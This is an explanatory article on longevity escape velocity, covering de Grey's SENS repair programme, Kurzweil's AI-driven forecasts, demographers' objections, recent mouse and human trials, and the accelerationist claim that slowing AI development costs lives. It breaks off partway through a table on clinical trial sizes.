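# Longevity escape velocity and the argument that faster AI would save lives

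## What is longevity escape velocity, and how is it supposed to work?

Longevity escape velocity is the state in which medicine improves fast enough that a person's remaining life expectancy, the average number of years that people of their age have left, no longer shrinks as they get older. Ordinarily it falls by most of a year with each year of age. At escape velocity, a 60-year-old with 25 years left on average would still have 25 or more at 61, and again at 62. Aubrey de Grey, a British biomedical gerontologist, developed the idea in the early 2000s, and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, popularized it. Both hold that people now alive may reach it, but many biologists and demographers of ageing reject the claim or its dates. Some advocates of faster AI argue that if advanced AI would bring such medicine, every delay in developing it means that people die who could have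 been saved.

Reaching escape velocity would not make anyone immortal, because people who did not age at all would still die of accidents, infections and violence. How long they lived would depend heavily on the age at which their mortality hazard (the chance of dying within a year, for someone alive at its start) stopped rising. In *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*, Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues (2026) calculated from Swiss death rates that if everyone kept the hazard of a 30-year-old, half would be dead after 1,759 years. With the hazard of a 110-year-old, half would be dead after one year.

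Slowing ageing is also different from reaching escape velocity. The risk of death rises roughly exponentially through adult life, and *The new biology of ageing* explains that a treatment that slows ageing makes this rise less steep. A treated person's risk still increases every year. Escape velocity doesn't require a less steep rise with age. In any one calendar year, 80-year-olds could still die at more than twice the rate of 70-year-olds, as long as death rates at every age fall fast enough that today's 70-year-old, on turning 80, faces the risk that 70-year-olds face now.

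### What published life expectancy leaves out

The life expectancy that newspapers report is usually a "period" figure. Statisticians take the death rates at every age in a single year and calculate how long someone would live on average if they faced those rates throughout their life, which nobody does. In France in 1930, the period figure for a newborn was 57 years, but the children born that year lived 69 years on average, according to Our World in Data's *On average, people have lived much longer than the period life expectancy*. They lived longer than the period figure because death rates fell as they grew up.

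Cohort life expectancy corrects for this by following people born in the same year and letting the rates change as they age. The Office for National Statistics puts the gap between the two measures at about 8 to 10 years for people born in England and Wales between 1950 and 2000. The gap is smaller when measured from adulthood. A British woman aged 26 in 2026 can expect another 58.0 years on the period measure and 62.6 on the cohort measure.

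Life expectancy at birth misleads older readers in a second way, because it averages in people who die young. A 60-year-old has already outlived those people, so they can expect to live past that average even if medicine never improves again.

None of this comes near escape velocity. In its May 2026 projections, the Office for National Statistics assumes that death rates up to age 90 will fall by 1.1% a year in the long run, with low and high variants of 0.5% and 1.9%. De Grey asked what would happen if they fell several times faster.

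### The 10% threshold

De Grey put the question in *Escape Velocity* (2004), a review of *Coping with Methuselah*, a collection of essays mostly on the economics of longer lives. He complained that its contributors had recognised that death rates fall over time but had not considered a fall of more than 2% a year. He reasoned that, in the age range where most people die, the risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age. If death rates at every age also fell by about 10% a year, a person's risk would stay roughly constant as they got older. De Grey called this rate of decline "actuarial escape velocity".

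The 10% figure is a reasonable approximation. Benjamin Gompertz, a British actuary, found in 1825 that death rates rise exponentially with age, and *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* gives their doubling time as about eight years, which is an increase of about 9% a year.

De Grey's paper has no worked example, so the one here is only an illustration of his rule. Suppose a person's hazard, or risk of death, is 1% a year, roughly that of someone about 60, and grows with age at a continuous rate of 10% a year. If death rates at every age also fall at a steady rate, the person's hazard grows at *k*, the difference between the two rates. The chance of surviving *t* years is then exp[−(0.01/*k*)(e^(*kt*) − 1)], and adding up that chance over all future years gives the average time left.

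| Yearly fall in death rates at every age | Yearly growth in the person's own hazard | Average years left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | about 20 |
| 2% | 8% | about 23 |
| 5% | 5% | about 30 |
| 9% | 1% | about 60 |
| 10% | None | 100 |

In the last row the yearly risk of death stays at 1%, and an event with a 1 in 100 chance each year takes 100 years on average to happen. Doubling or quadrupling today's 1% yearly rate of progress adds only a few years of life, while going from 9% to 10% adds as many as going from zero to 9%. A person can therefore accept every official projection and still find de Grey's conclusion startling, because it concerns rates of progress that no population has experienced.

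In Fight Aging!'s *Rafal Smigrodzki on Actuarial Escape Velocity* (2005), Smigrodzki, a researcher broadly sympathetic to de Grey, pointed out that bare escape velocity would only hold a person's risk of death steady. A 50-year-old would still face a 50-year-old's risk at 70 and at 100, until eventually nobody of that generation was left. The outlook is worse for people who start at 70 and hopeless for the very old. De Grey called the analysis "quite correct" and replied that he had always predicted more than a steady risk. He expected people who only just reached escape velocity to return, a few decades later, to the health and death rates of young adults.

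His best-known claim makes sense only with that reply. If the 10% decline continues indefinitely, de Grey wrote in 2004, the first person to reach 1,000 is probably only 5 to 10 years younger than the first to reach 150. He compared ageing to falling off a cliff with a jet-pack, where a small difference in when it fires decides who hits the rocks. People who get the first therapies barely in time spend many frail years at high risk, and most live only 20 or 30 years longer than their parents. People slightly younger never become so frail, and they pass through even biological middle age quickly.

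The divide would be less sharp if the hazard only stopped rising. At the rates in the table, someone ten years younger has a hazard about 2.7 times lower, and so has about 270 years left instead of 100. Getting from 270 to 1,000 requires the hazard to keep falling after it stops rising. Some of that might happen without extra treatment if risk rises more slowly at extreme ages, which is disputed. The rest has to come from rejuvenation, meaning treatments that make an old body biologically younger.

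### Buying time to buy more time

Nobody, including de Grey, expects a first treatment to do all this, but he argues that it does not have to. People already live so long that a 30% increase in healthy lifespan would give its first beneficiaries about another 20 years. That is a long time in science, so a second generation of treatments could arrive within it and add another 30%, and so on.

De Grey (2006) describes this step in more detail in *Modest and dramatic human life extension*. Suppose a set of therapies removes about half of the accumulated ageing damage from people who would otherwise have 25 years left. They become biologically younger by 15 to 20 years, then age at about half their former speed, and return to their pre-treatment biological age 30 years after treatment. If medicine did not improve in the meantime, they would die perhaps 40 years later than they otherwise would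 have, but de Grey's central claim is that it would improve.

The therapies must keep improving, because the same therapy works less well the second time. *Ending Aging* (2007), by de Grey and the science writer Michael Rae, explains why in a chapter that also appeared separately as an essay, de Grey (2007), in *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*. A 60-year-old has 60 years' worth of both "easy" damage, which the first therapies can remove, and "difficult" damage, which they cannot. After treatment, this person is biologically 60 again at a calendar age of about 80, with 20 years' worth of easy damage and 80 of difficult. Repeating the old treatment now adds perhaps ten years, and the next repeat adds fewer, so it soon fails to keep up with ageing. To restore the 80-year-old properly, the therapies of that time must repair damage that the first ones could not.

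Longevity escape velocity is easier to reach in long-lived species because each treatment gives researchers more time to develop the next one. If a treatment extends a mouse's remaining life from one year to three, the mouse will have one year left again after two years, and researchers will have learned almost nothing in that time. With people, researchers would have two decades before the next treatment was needed.

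Phoenix and de Grey (2007), in *A model of aging as accumulated damage matches observed mortality patterns*, simulated the accumulation of damage, checked that the simulation reproduced the ages at which people in well-protected populations die, and then added repair. They concluded that once therapies passed a threshold of effectiveness, a plausible rate of improvement would be enough to maintain longevity escape velocity. In the book, de Grey estimated that the damage therapies can't repair would have to halve every 40 years at first, and less often later. Only the average rate has to hold, so faster progress in one decade can make up for slower progress in another.

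The simulation estimates how fast medicine would need to improve, which sounds undemanding at forty years, but it doesn't predict how fast medicine will improve. The argument assumes that each new round of therapy arrives before the remaining damage kills, and that it treats whatever is killing people by then. Some of those causes will be unfamiliar. De Grey himself expects that fixing the known forms of damage will reveal others that nobody has seen, because nobody has yet lived long enough to die of them.

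De Grey bases his confidence on the history of technology. Inventors failed for centuries to fly, but after the Wright brothers succeeded, progress was steady. Lindbergh crossed the Atlantic 24 years later, the first commercial jetliner followed after another 22, and Concorde after another 20. He argues that first breakthroughs are hard to predict but refinements are not. This fits those 66 years reasonably well, but aviation's later stall weakens the argument. De Grey (2007) partly conceded this in *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed*, when he asked where the flying cars were and answered that people could not be bothered. Existing airliners kept flying through that stall, but a similar one in anti-ageing research would be fatal to patients waiting for the next therapy, because they would keep ageing.

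### Repair instead of slowing: the SENS programme

De Grey's plan for the first round is called SENS, for Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence. Senescence is the technical word for ageing, and "negligible" means too slow to detect. Most of his colleagues who hoped to intervene in ageing wanted to slow it, for instance with drugs that mimic the effects of a very low-calorie diet. De Grey thought this would achieve little in people. He read the animal evidence as showing that restricting food adds about the same amount of time to life in every species, six months to a year, which is a lot for a mouse but very little for a person.

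Metabolism causes damage that builds up throughout life, yet most people function well until about middle age, so the body must be able to tolerate damage up to some level. Repairing enough damage to bring an older person back below that level should therefore restore function, while slowing the build-up does little for someone who already has 60 years of it. Repair also requires less knowledge. According to a later account of SENS published by MIT Technology Review, engineers need an inventory of the damage, which they can get by comparing old bodies with young ones, and can ignore most of the metabolism that causes it.

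SENS Research Foundation's *The SENS Approach* pairs each of the inventory's seven entries with a remedy and refers readers to *Ending Aging* for the full case. Bess's summary of that book, in *Appendix C*, has the same seven pairs.

| Damage | What goes wrong | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cell loss and shrinking tissue | Cells die and the body does not replace them | Stem cells and tissue engineering |
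| Death-resistant cells | Worn-out cells linger and harm their surroundings | Targeted destruction of those cells |
| Cancerous cells | Changes in the DNA of the nucleus, or in the chemical marks on it, let cells multiply without limit | Removal of the machinery that lengthens telomeres, the chromosome caps that a cell uses up as it divides |
| Mutations in mitochondria | The structures that supply a cell's energy lose working genes of their own | Backup copies of the genes for 13 proteins, placed in the cell's nucleus |
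| Waste inside cells | Material piles up that the cell cannot digest | New digestive enzymes, which de Grey proposed to take from microbes |
| Waste between cells | Deposits gather in the spaces around cells | Stimulating the immune system to clear them |
| Stiffening tissue | Chemical cross-links tie long-lived proteins together, in artery walls for example | Molecules that cut the links, and tissue engineering |

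The list includes only age-related changes that are side effects of metabolism and do harm once enough of them accumulate. De Grey leaves out mutations in the nucleus that do not lead to cancer because he thinks they accumulate too slowly to matter until people are several times as old as anyone now gets. If he is wrong, there is an eighth kind of damage, and the list has no remedy for it. The seven remedies were also not ready in 2007. De Grey acknowledged that no method of gene delivery could safely reach every cell, which the mitochondrial remedy requires, and that the existing link-cutting compounds might break some cross-links and would surely miss others.

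He proposed "robust mouse rejuvenation" as a test of the whole package. Researchers would take mice of a long-lived strain, begin treatment only when the animals had lived two-thirds of their normal lifespan, and triple the time they had left. He expected the announcement of such mice to convince the public that ageing was treatable, long before any human therapy existed.

### Kurzweil's route through computing

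Kurzweil makes the same bridging argument as de Grey, but with different steps and little interest in listing types of damage. *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever* (2004), which he wrote with the physician Terry Grossman, describes three bridges. The first is what people can do already, and the book prescribes diet, exercise and many supplements. This is meant to keep readers alive until the second bridge, biotechnology, which should keep them alive until the third, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence.

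In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicts that computing will speed up medicine by turning it into an information technology, with AI simulating biological processes that researchers once had to study slowly in living tissue. He expects information technologies to improve at an accelerating pace, machine intelligence to match human intelligence within 25 years and then far surpass it, and intelligent microscopic robots to work inside the body.

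By the time of *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil had also given AI a larger role in the earlier stages. In his account in Fortune, AI-driven discoveries in drugs and nutrition don't cure ageing, but they extend many lives during the 2020s for long enough to reach the third bridge. Nanorobots would then monitor the blood, adjust its hormones, nutrients and oxygen, remove toxins, and eventually take over from failing organs. He expects "the most diligent and informed people" to reach escape velocity by around 2030. He also writes in the book that the first person who will live to 1,000 may already have been born, which Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) counted among the book's most epic claims.

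De Grey's argument therefore needs a first set of repairs that works, followed by improvement that can be much slower than that of computer chips, while Kurzweil's needs medicine to improve as fast as chips have. In his 2006 talk, de Grey doubted that it would. He said that accelerating trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, sometimes peter out when people lose interest, and that Kurzweil's reasoning relied heavily on people staying interested. He thought escape velocity was much more likely than the singularity, Kurzweil's term for the point when machine intelligence rapidly outpaces human intelligence.

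## What do biologists and demographers object, and what has the evidence shown?

Many specialists in ageing doubted that de Grey had a workable plan. In 2005 Huber Warner and 27 other biogerontologists criticised it sharply in *Science fact and the SENS agenda*. They agreed with him that basic research on ageing deserved more support, but pointed out that none of his proposed repairs had by itself lengthened the life of any organism. They accused him of treating untested proposals as scientific ideas. They also raised the side effects of his remedy for cancer, which would delete the telomere-lengthening genes in cells throughout the body.

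De Grey (2005), in *Like it or not, life-extension research extends beyond biogerontology*, replied that SENS is engineering, and that engineers don't expect one component to do the job of the whole machine. He wrote that the separate parts of a car don't move when someone pours burning petrol on them, yet nobody held that against Henry Ford. The comparison has some force, because if several kinds of damage can each kill an old animal, repairing only one may add little to its life. This explains why evidence for SENS might be missing, but it isn't evidence that SENS works. Ford could show doubters a car that ran, while de Grey had no mouse to show that the combined repairs worked.

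### A prize for proving SENS wrong

MIT Technology Review and a foundation started by de Grey then offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist who could show that SENS was "so wrong that it was unworthy of learned debate" (*Is Defeating Aging Only a Dream?*, MIT Technology Review, 2006). They received five entries, and three met the terms.

The best of them, *Life Extension Pseudoscience and the SENS Plan* by Estep, Kaeberlein and seven colleagues, called SENS pseudoscience and listed 20 typical features of such plans, including an aggressive timetable, dependence on a therapy that does not exist, and accusing opponents of causing deaths through delay. A list like this is weak evidence, since many ambitious projects would match several items in their early years. The paper made a more specific case against the cancer remedy, which would require deleting several genes in each of several trillion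 cells, many orders of magnitude beyond any available method. The remedy might also do harm, since mice bred without part of telomerase, the enzyme that lengthens telomeres, got more cancers of certain types and died younger once their telomeres had shrunk to human length.

The five judges, who included the geneticist Craig Venter and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, decided that no entry met the test. Its terms favoured de Grey, because an untested plan is hard to disprove. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote for the panel that SENS was a collection of mostly untested hypotheses that nobody had conclusively disproved. He added that he would be surprised if most of de Grey's claims proved right. The magazine still paid Estep's team $10,000 for careful scholarship.

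In *Preston Estep et al. Dissent*, Estep objected that the panel had no experts on ageing and had not checked de Grey's evidence. For example, de Grey had cited a mouse study as a sign that changes build up more slowly with age in the chemical marks that switch genes on and off. Estep's team pointed out that only a mutant strain levelled off, while the normal mice got worse at every age measured.

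De Grey counts such changes, like mutations in the nucleus, as damage only if they cause cancer. Researchers have not settled whether he is right. Efimov and colleagues argued in 2026 that mutations in body cells limit human lifespan, and Steele (2026), in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, notes that many estimates of a limit are near 150 years. A limit of 150 would still allow decades of extra life, but it would rule out de Grey's 1,000-year-olds unless medicine could repair the mutations too.

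### Common ground with mainstream research

Most ageing research now uses a different list, the "hallmarks of aging", which Carlos López-Otín and colleagues published in 2013 and extended in 2023. García-Barranquero and Pérez-González (2025), in *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging*, found that the two frameworks share much the same premises. Both treat ageing as the result of several interconnected processes in cells and molecules, and assume that medicine can change its course. De Grey himself has argued that their categories largely match. On these points he was closer to the later consensus than the tone of the debate in 2005 and 2006 would suggest.

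Researchers who use the hallmarks and SENS advocates still dispute how much evidence a treatment needs and how much it could achieve. To count as a hallmark, a process must appear in normal ageing, speed ageing up when researchers make it worse, and slow ageing down when they relieve it. The last condition is close to what Warner's group had asked for and de Grey had refused, which was evidence that each intervention has an effect on its own. Researchers who use the hallmarks also want to know how a treatment works, partly to anticipate side effects. SENS advocates are content with a correlation between treatment and reduced damage, and they tend to blame thin evidence on a lack of money.

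Researchers who study the hallmarks of ageing mostly aim at more years of good health. They doubt that clearing damage would abolish ageing, which may emerge from interactions between genes, environment and many processes. David Gems and João Pedro de Magalhães criticise the hallmarks themselves and question whether damage is the main driver of ageing. If they are right, SENS has the wrong target, and its resemblance to the hallmarks does not support it.

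### What death rates show

Demographers can leave the biology open and ask whether life expectancy is rising at anything like the necessary pace. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), Jay Olshansky and colleagues studied eight of the longest-lived countries (Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), plus Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019. They defined "radical" life extension as a rise in life expectancy at birth of about 0.3 years per calendar year, far short of escape velocity. According to Lifespan.io's *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, they concluded that no developed country had kept up even this pace since the late twentieth century.

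People born recently in the ten populations had, on average, a 5.1% chance of reaching 100 if female and 1.8% if male. Hong Kong had the highest figures, 12.8% and 4.4%. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* gives 3.1% and 1.3% for the United States. According to the abstract, quoted in Farrelly's *Nature Aging Analysis on Radical Life Extension* (2024), survival to 100 is unlikely to exceed 15% for women and 5% for men.

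Each further year of life expectancy also requires a large fall in death rates. Raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would take a 9.5% cut, and raising women's from 88 to 89 would take a 20.3% cut. The men's figure is close to de Grey's 10% threshold, but his threshold has to be met every year. If death rates fell by 1.1% a year, as Britain's statisticians assume for the long run, the men's cut would take about nine years.

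Advocates of life extension mostly accept these numbers but reject the title. De Grey said the paper gave solid evidence that large gains require breakthroughs against ageing, but no basis for calling those breakthroughs implausible. Fight Aging! similarly replied that the past record comes from a medical industry that treated the symptoms of ageing and not its causes. William Mair, a Harvard biologist with no stake in SENS, agreed in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024) that retrospective data cannot show whether anyone will break the limit, because nobody had deployed a strategy for doing so. Olshansky's team also wrote that their limits "are not brick walls", and their conclusion applies only if medicine can't markedly slow biological ageing.

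So the two sides differ mainly over how likely a breakthrough is, and they can't work that out from thirty years of death rates. They are also less clearly divided than the quarrel over SENS suggests. Steven Austad, who signed the 2005 attack on de Grey, had bet Olshansky in 2000 that the first person to reach 150 was already alive. He said the new paper didn't affect the bet, because both men had always agreed that the outcome depended on a breakthrough. Matt Kaeberlein, who had joined in calling SENS pseudoscience, said that targeting biological ageing was necessary for going much beyond present limits.

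A newer forecast, *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025), uses several methods to project cohort life expectancy. It finds that generations born between 1939 and 2000 may gain substantially less than their predecessors did. More than half of the slowdown comes from trends in deaths under the age of five, which fell sharply for earlier generations. That part has little to do with whether doctors can treat ageing. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (2026) also reports slowing gains in much of Western Europe, but continued improvement in northern Italy, Switzerland and parts of Spain. It notes that many experts in the 1960s thought death rates had little further to fall, shortly before better prevention and treatment of heart disease lowered them again.

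That precedent is encouraging for ordinary progress, but even optimistic demographers never expected escape velocity. In *In Methuselah's Mould* (2004), James Vaupel predicted that life expectancy would keep rising by 2.5 years a decade or slightly more, so that the highest national figure might reach 100 in six decades, "but not 500". *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections* (2021) puts the chance that someone reaches 126 this century at about 89%, and 130 at nearly 13%. Those odds assume that extreme old age stays as deadly as it is now. They would not apply to a person who reached escape velocity, but nothing in the death rates suggests that anyone is close.

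### De Grey's forecasts and the first mouse study

De Grey made dated predictions that can be compared with events. In 2004 he gave a high probability of robust mouse rejuvenation within ten years if funders provided about $100 million a year, and thought human therapies were at least 25 and perhaps 100 years away. He was more optimistic in a description of SENS that Estep and colleagues quoted in 2006, where he expected all parts of the project to work in mice within ten years and said that getting them all to work in people "might take only another 10".

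Neither mouse forecast came true. The first was conditional on a level of funding that SENS did not get, so its failure is weaker evidence about the biology than it seems. But investors have since put far larger sums into other approaches to ageing, which have received most of the money for anti-ageing research. Altos Labs, a company working on cell rejuvenation, started in 2022 with $3 billion, according to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026). That equals 30 years of the funding de Grey requested.

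De Grey now heads the LEV Foundation, which ran its first study of combined treatments from early 2023 to early 2025. Its *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* sets a goal of adding 12 months to both the average and maximum lifespan of mice that normally live 30 months and start treatment at 18 months. That would double their remaining life, which is an easier goal than the tripling he used to ask for.

The study used 1,000 mice, 500 of each sex, in groups of 50. At about 19 months, different groups received different combinations of four treatments:

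- rapamycin, a drug that imitates some effects of a low-calorie diet, mixed into their food for life;
- a senolytic, which is a drug meant to kill worn-out cells;
- gene therapy to restore telomerase;
- blood-forming stem cells from young donors.

Only some of this mixture is SENS as de Grey first described it. Rapamycin slows ageing but does not repair damage. The telomerase therapy lengthens telomeres, whereas his cancer remedy would prevent cells from ever lengthening them. The mixture did not address stiffened tissue or mitochondrial mutations.

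The early results looked good. In May 2024, LEV Foundation (2024) reported that, counting from the start of the study, female mice given all four treatments had taken 1.66 times as long as untreated mice to fall to the same level of survival, and males 1.50 times as long. The target was 2. By the time the last mouse died, in February 2025, de Grey was calling the result a "qualified win". The combination raised average lifespan but did not radically extend maximum lifespan, and he acknowledged in LEV Foundation (2025) that calorie restriction and drugs that mimic it had been achieving about as much for decades.

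The comparison between groups fit the repair theory less well, at least in females. Females given only rapamycin lived almost as long as those given all four treatments. Those given the other three treatments without rapamycin had a median lifespan only a week shorter than the full-treatment group's, but the rest then died quickly, the last at about the same age as the last untreated mice. LEV Foundation (2024) took this to mean that the repairs had worked but wore off after a year, and so need repeating. That is plausible, because the mice got each repair only at the start, but it remains a guess until someone repeats the doses.

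The results in males were more favorable to de Grey. For most of the study, males on all four treatments survived better than those on rapamycin alone, although the last three males on rapamycin alone outlived every male on the full combination. Males given only the senolytic or only the telomerase therapy did worse than untreated males. The foundation suspects that the senolytic broke down in the gut. De Grey warned that with 50 mice in a group, a few unusual deaths can change the end of a survival curve.

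Drugs can extend the lives of mammals, even when treatment starts late in life. Jackson Laboratory's *ITP survival analysis* records that, in a large American testing programme, female mice given rapamycin from 20 months of age had a median lifespan of 1,005 days, against 886 for untreated ones. By de Grey's measure, that is a ratio of about 1.4. NIH's *GLP-1 treatment late in life extends lifespan in animal model* reports a gain of nearly 100 days in females given semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug, from the same age. Combining drugs can help. Max Planck Society's *Live longer* (2025) describes an increase in lifespan of around 30% from rapamycin with the cancer drug trametinib, compared with 15 to 20% from rapamycin alone. But the two gains from late treatment are roughly a third of the 12 months that de Grey wants, and none of the drugs was designed to repair damage.

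LEV Foundation's next study would use 2,000 mice and eight interventions, with repeated treatments and rapamycin for every treated animal. The foundation hoped to begin in the second half of 2025 if it could raise the roughly $5 million it estimates the study would cost, a twentieth of what de Grey had wanted for a single year.

### Kurzweil's dates and the first human trials

Kurzweil's forecasts are harder to test because their dates are still in the future, but those dates have begun to move later. *Age reversal technologies in 2024, longevity escape velocity by 2029?* (Pereira, July 2024) discussed a date of 2029, and Kurzweil himself said around 2030 that year. By June 2026 he was predicting 2032, according to The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* (2026). The predicted date was therefore about as far away in 2026 as in 2024. Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*,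 describes scientists as intrigued but far from convinced.

The starting point of the forecast is also doubtful. Pereira's article relies on the claim that people already gain about four months of life expectancy for every year they age, so reaching escape velocity would take only eight more. Olshansky's team looked for a gain of roughly that size, 0.3 years per year, after 1990 and did not find it. Steele puts the gain at a couple of months per year.

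The closest thing to a test of rejuvenation in people is partial cellular reprogramming, which briefly switches on genes that are normally active in embryos. It aims to return old cells to a younger state without changing their type. The first human trial began in April 2026, when a doctor in California injected a treatment called ER-100, which carries three of these genes, into the eye of a man in his early 70s with glaucoma. David Sinclair, the Harvard geneticist who helped to invent it, ridiculed the idea of very long lives in 2004, saying, "We won't be seeing any Methuselahs around." He now hopes that ER-100 will be a first step towards reversing ageing altogether.

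The trial will eventually include 12 patients and will test whether a single injection is safe. Sinclair's team chose the eye partly because it is enclosed, which limits the danger. Treating a whole body would be much riskier, since cells that revert too far could become cancerous. Even if a patient recovered some sight, that would not show that the treatment lengthens life, because glaucoma damages the optic nerve and does not kill.

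Other new therapies have produced stronger results in people, though for particular diseases. Steele describes several, which provide different kinds of evidence.

| Treatment | What researchers are measuring or have found | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| ER-100 | Whether one injection harms patients with glaucoma | Safety |
| Editing of the PCSK9 gene in the liver | A large fall in cholesterol | A change in a biomarker, a measurement linked to later disease |
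| Insulin-producing cells grown from stem cells | 10 of 12 people with type 1 diabetes no longer needed injections | Recovery of a lost function |

The diabetes result is closest to what de Grey had in mind, since the treatment replaces cells that the body has lost. But type 1 diabetes is not a disease of ageing, and restoring one kind of cell leaves the rest of the body as old as before. Lower cholesterol should reduce heart attacks and so help people live longer, as medicine has done for decades.

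No trial has yet shown that a rejuvenation therapy lengthens human life. Biomarkers of "biological age" can be measured sooner than lifespan, but a treatment can improve them without delaying death. Early survival results can also mislead. Among LEV Foundation's female mice, the group without rapamycin looked like a success for a year, even on survival. Deaths are a better measure than biomarkers but take longer to count. Among 1,000 people aged about 60, roughly ten die in a year, so a drug that halved their risk would save five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 people in each group, the difference would be about 50 deaths, which would be hard to attribute to chance. Researchers would first need a treatment safe enough to give to thousands of healthy people. Even a successful trial would establish only the first round of de Grey's sequence.

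The ER-100 trial could take up to five years. If it takes all five, the first safety results for reprogramming in 12 human eyes will be complete in 2031, a year before Kurzweil expects longevity escape velocity.

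## How does this become an argument for faster AI, and would AI bring it sooner?

Kurzweil's forecast depends on AI. If he is right, anyone who slows AI down also postpones longevity escape velocity, and people will die in the meantime who could have lived for centuries. Accelerationists, who want developers to build AI faster or at least not to slow down deliberately, can put the argument in five steps:

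1. Medicine can bring ageing under control.
2. Advanced AI would achieve this much sooner than human researchers could alone.
3. Slowing AI therefore delays it.
4. People who die during the delay lose very long lives.
5. The safety gained from the delay does not outweigh that loss.

A weaker version of the argument relies only on ordinary cures. Escape velocity strengthens it, first because each person who dies too early to benefit loses more years of life. Suppose about ten of every 1,000 people aged 60 die in a year, and a new drug would have given each of them ten more years. Delaying the drug by a year then means losing 100 years of life. If they would instead have reached escape velocity and then regained the death rates of young adults, each might have lived another 1,000 years, and the same delay would mean losing 10,000.

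The arrival date also matters much more than it does for an ordinary drug, which might add only a few years of life. Someone who just misses escape velocity may lose centuries that a slightly younger neighbour gets. Steele compares today's middle-aged people to an elf in Tolkien's world who oversleeps and misses the last ship to the Undying Lands by minutes.

### From de Grey to the AI companies

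De Grey complained about deadly delays long before the argument was about AI. In 2005 he argued that his colleagues' resistance to debating how to postpone ageing was "costing lives". He also wrote, in *Life extension, human rights, and the rational refinement of repugnance*, that hesitation over a "war on ageing" was already delaying a cure. He wanted open debate and research funding, so the main loss if he was wrong would be money. Accelerationists have more to prove because faster AI might itself kill people.

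Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, applied the complaint to AI in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his view that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together. He also wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". In a passage quoted by Fortune (2023), he called deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been held back, "a form of murder".

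Andreessen's examples were car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, according to TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto*. Preventing these would save many people, who would then grow old and die as people do now. His accusation therefore rests on ordinary deaths, and the centuries of life that escape velocity would add do not strengthen it.

Some technology leaders have since made larger promises. In November 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AI could make death a choice and predicted major medical advances within 18 months (TechSpot, *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice*, 2026). Making death a choice is close to escape velocity, but his 18-month prediction applies only to the medical advances.

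Not everyone who hopes AI will lengthen lives opposes slowing it down. Bryan Johnson, the entrepreneur behind the "Don't Die" movement, believes that if he lives another 30 years, he could see AI slow or reverse his ageing. But *Longevity meets AI* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes an interview in which he said that nobody knows enough to tell whether AI is leading to utopia, dystopia or extinction. Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and still wants to slow it down. The versions of the argument for faster AI that explicitly weigh very long lives against the danger of AI come from an essay by Matthew Barnett and a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

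### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei also made the most detailed case that AI would speed up medicine, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024). He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at once, each thinking 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He predicts that such AI would achieve the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

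Amodei starts from the claim that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that talent matters more than luck. Many came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that hundreds of such discoveries are already possible for someone clever enough to make the connection, and that AI could pursue many of them in parallel.

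He doesn't think intelligence is enough by itself. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, biological data are often poor, living systems are hard to predict, and human trials have to follow the law. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones. For these reasons he is "very skeptical" that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year.

Amodei predicts that the human lifespan will double to about 150, after which people "may be able to reach 'escape velocity'", with no guarantee that biology allows it. This is the weakest part of his case. He points out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so another doubling would continue the trend. But he acknowledges that the earlier gains came mostly from preventing premature deaths, many of them in childhood. Once childhood deaths are rare, preventing more of them adds little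 to life expectancy. Olshansky's team found that the gains have since slowed. Amodei also cites drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and turtles that live for 200 years. The turtles' lifespan doesn't show that medicine could make a 60-year-old human live that long.

Amodei notes in a footnote that even if AI doubled the human lifespan within ten years, people might not know it by then. A patient treated at 60 would have to live for decades before anyone could be sure.

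### How quickly could anyone prove that a treatment works?

Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months because the vaccines worked so well. He expects highly effective treatments designed by AI to take about a year from start to finish.

Ruxandra Teslo, who campaigns for faster clinical trials, disputes this in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (Teslo, 2026). She separates a trial's chance of success from its speed. About 10% of drugs that enter human trials succeed. If AI raised that to 100%, the same number of trials would yield ten times as many medicines, but each trial would still need to recruit patients and wait for them to get better or worse. She writes that showing an ageing treatment's effect on deaths or lasting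 good health would mean following large numbers of people for decades.

Whether it takes decades depends on what the treatment does. One illustration uses hypothetical groups of 10,000 people whose yearly risk of death starts at 1% and grows by 10% a year.

| Group | Deaths in the first year | Deaths in five years |
|---|---|---|
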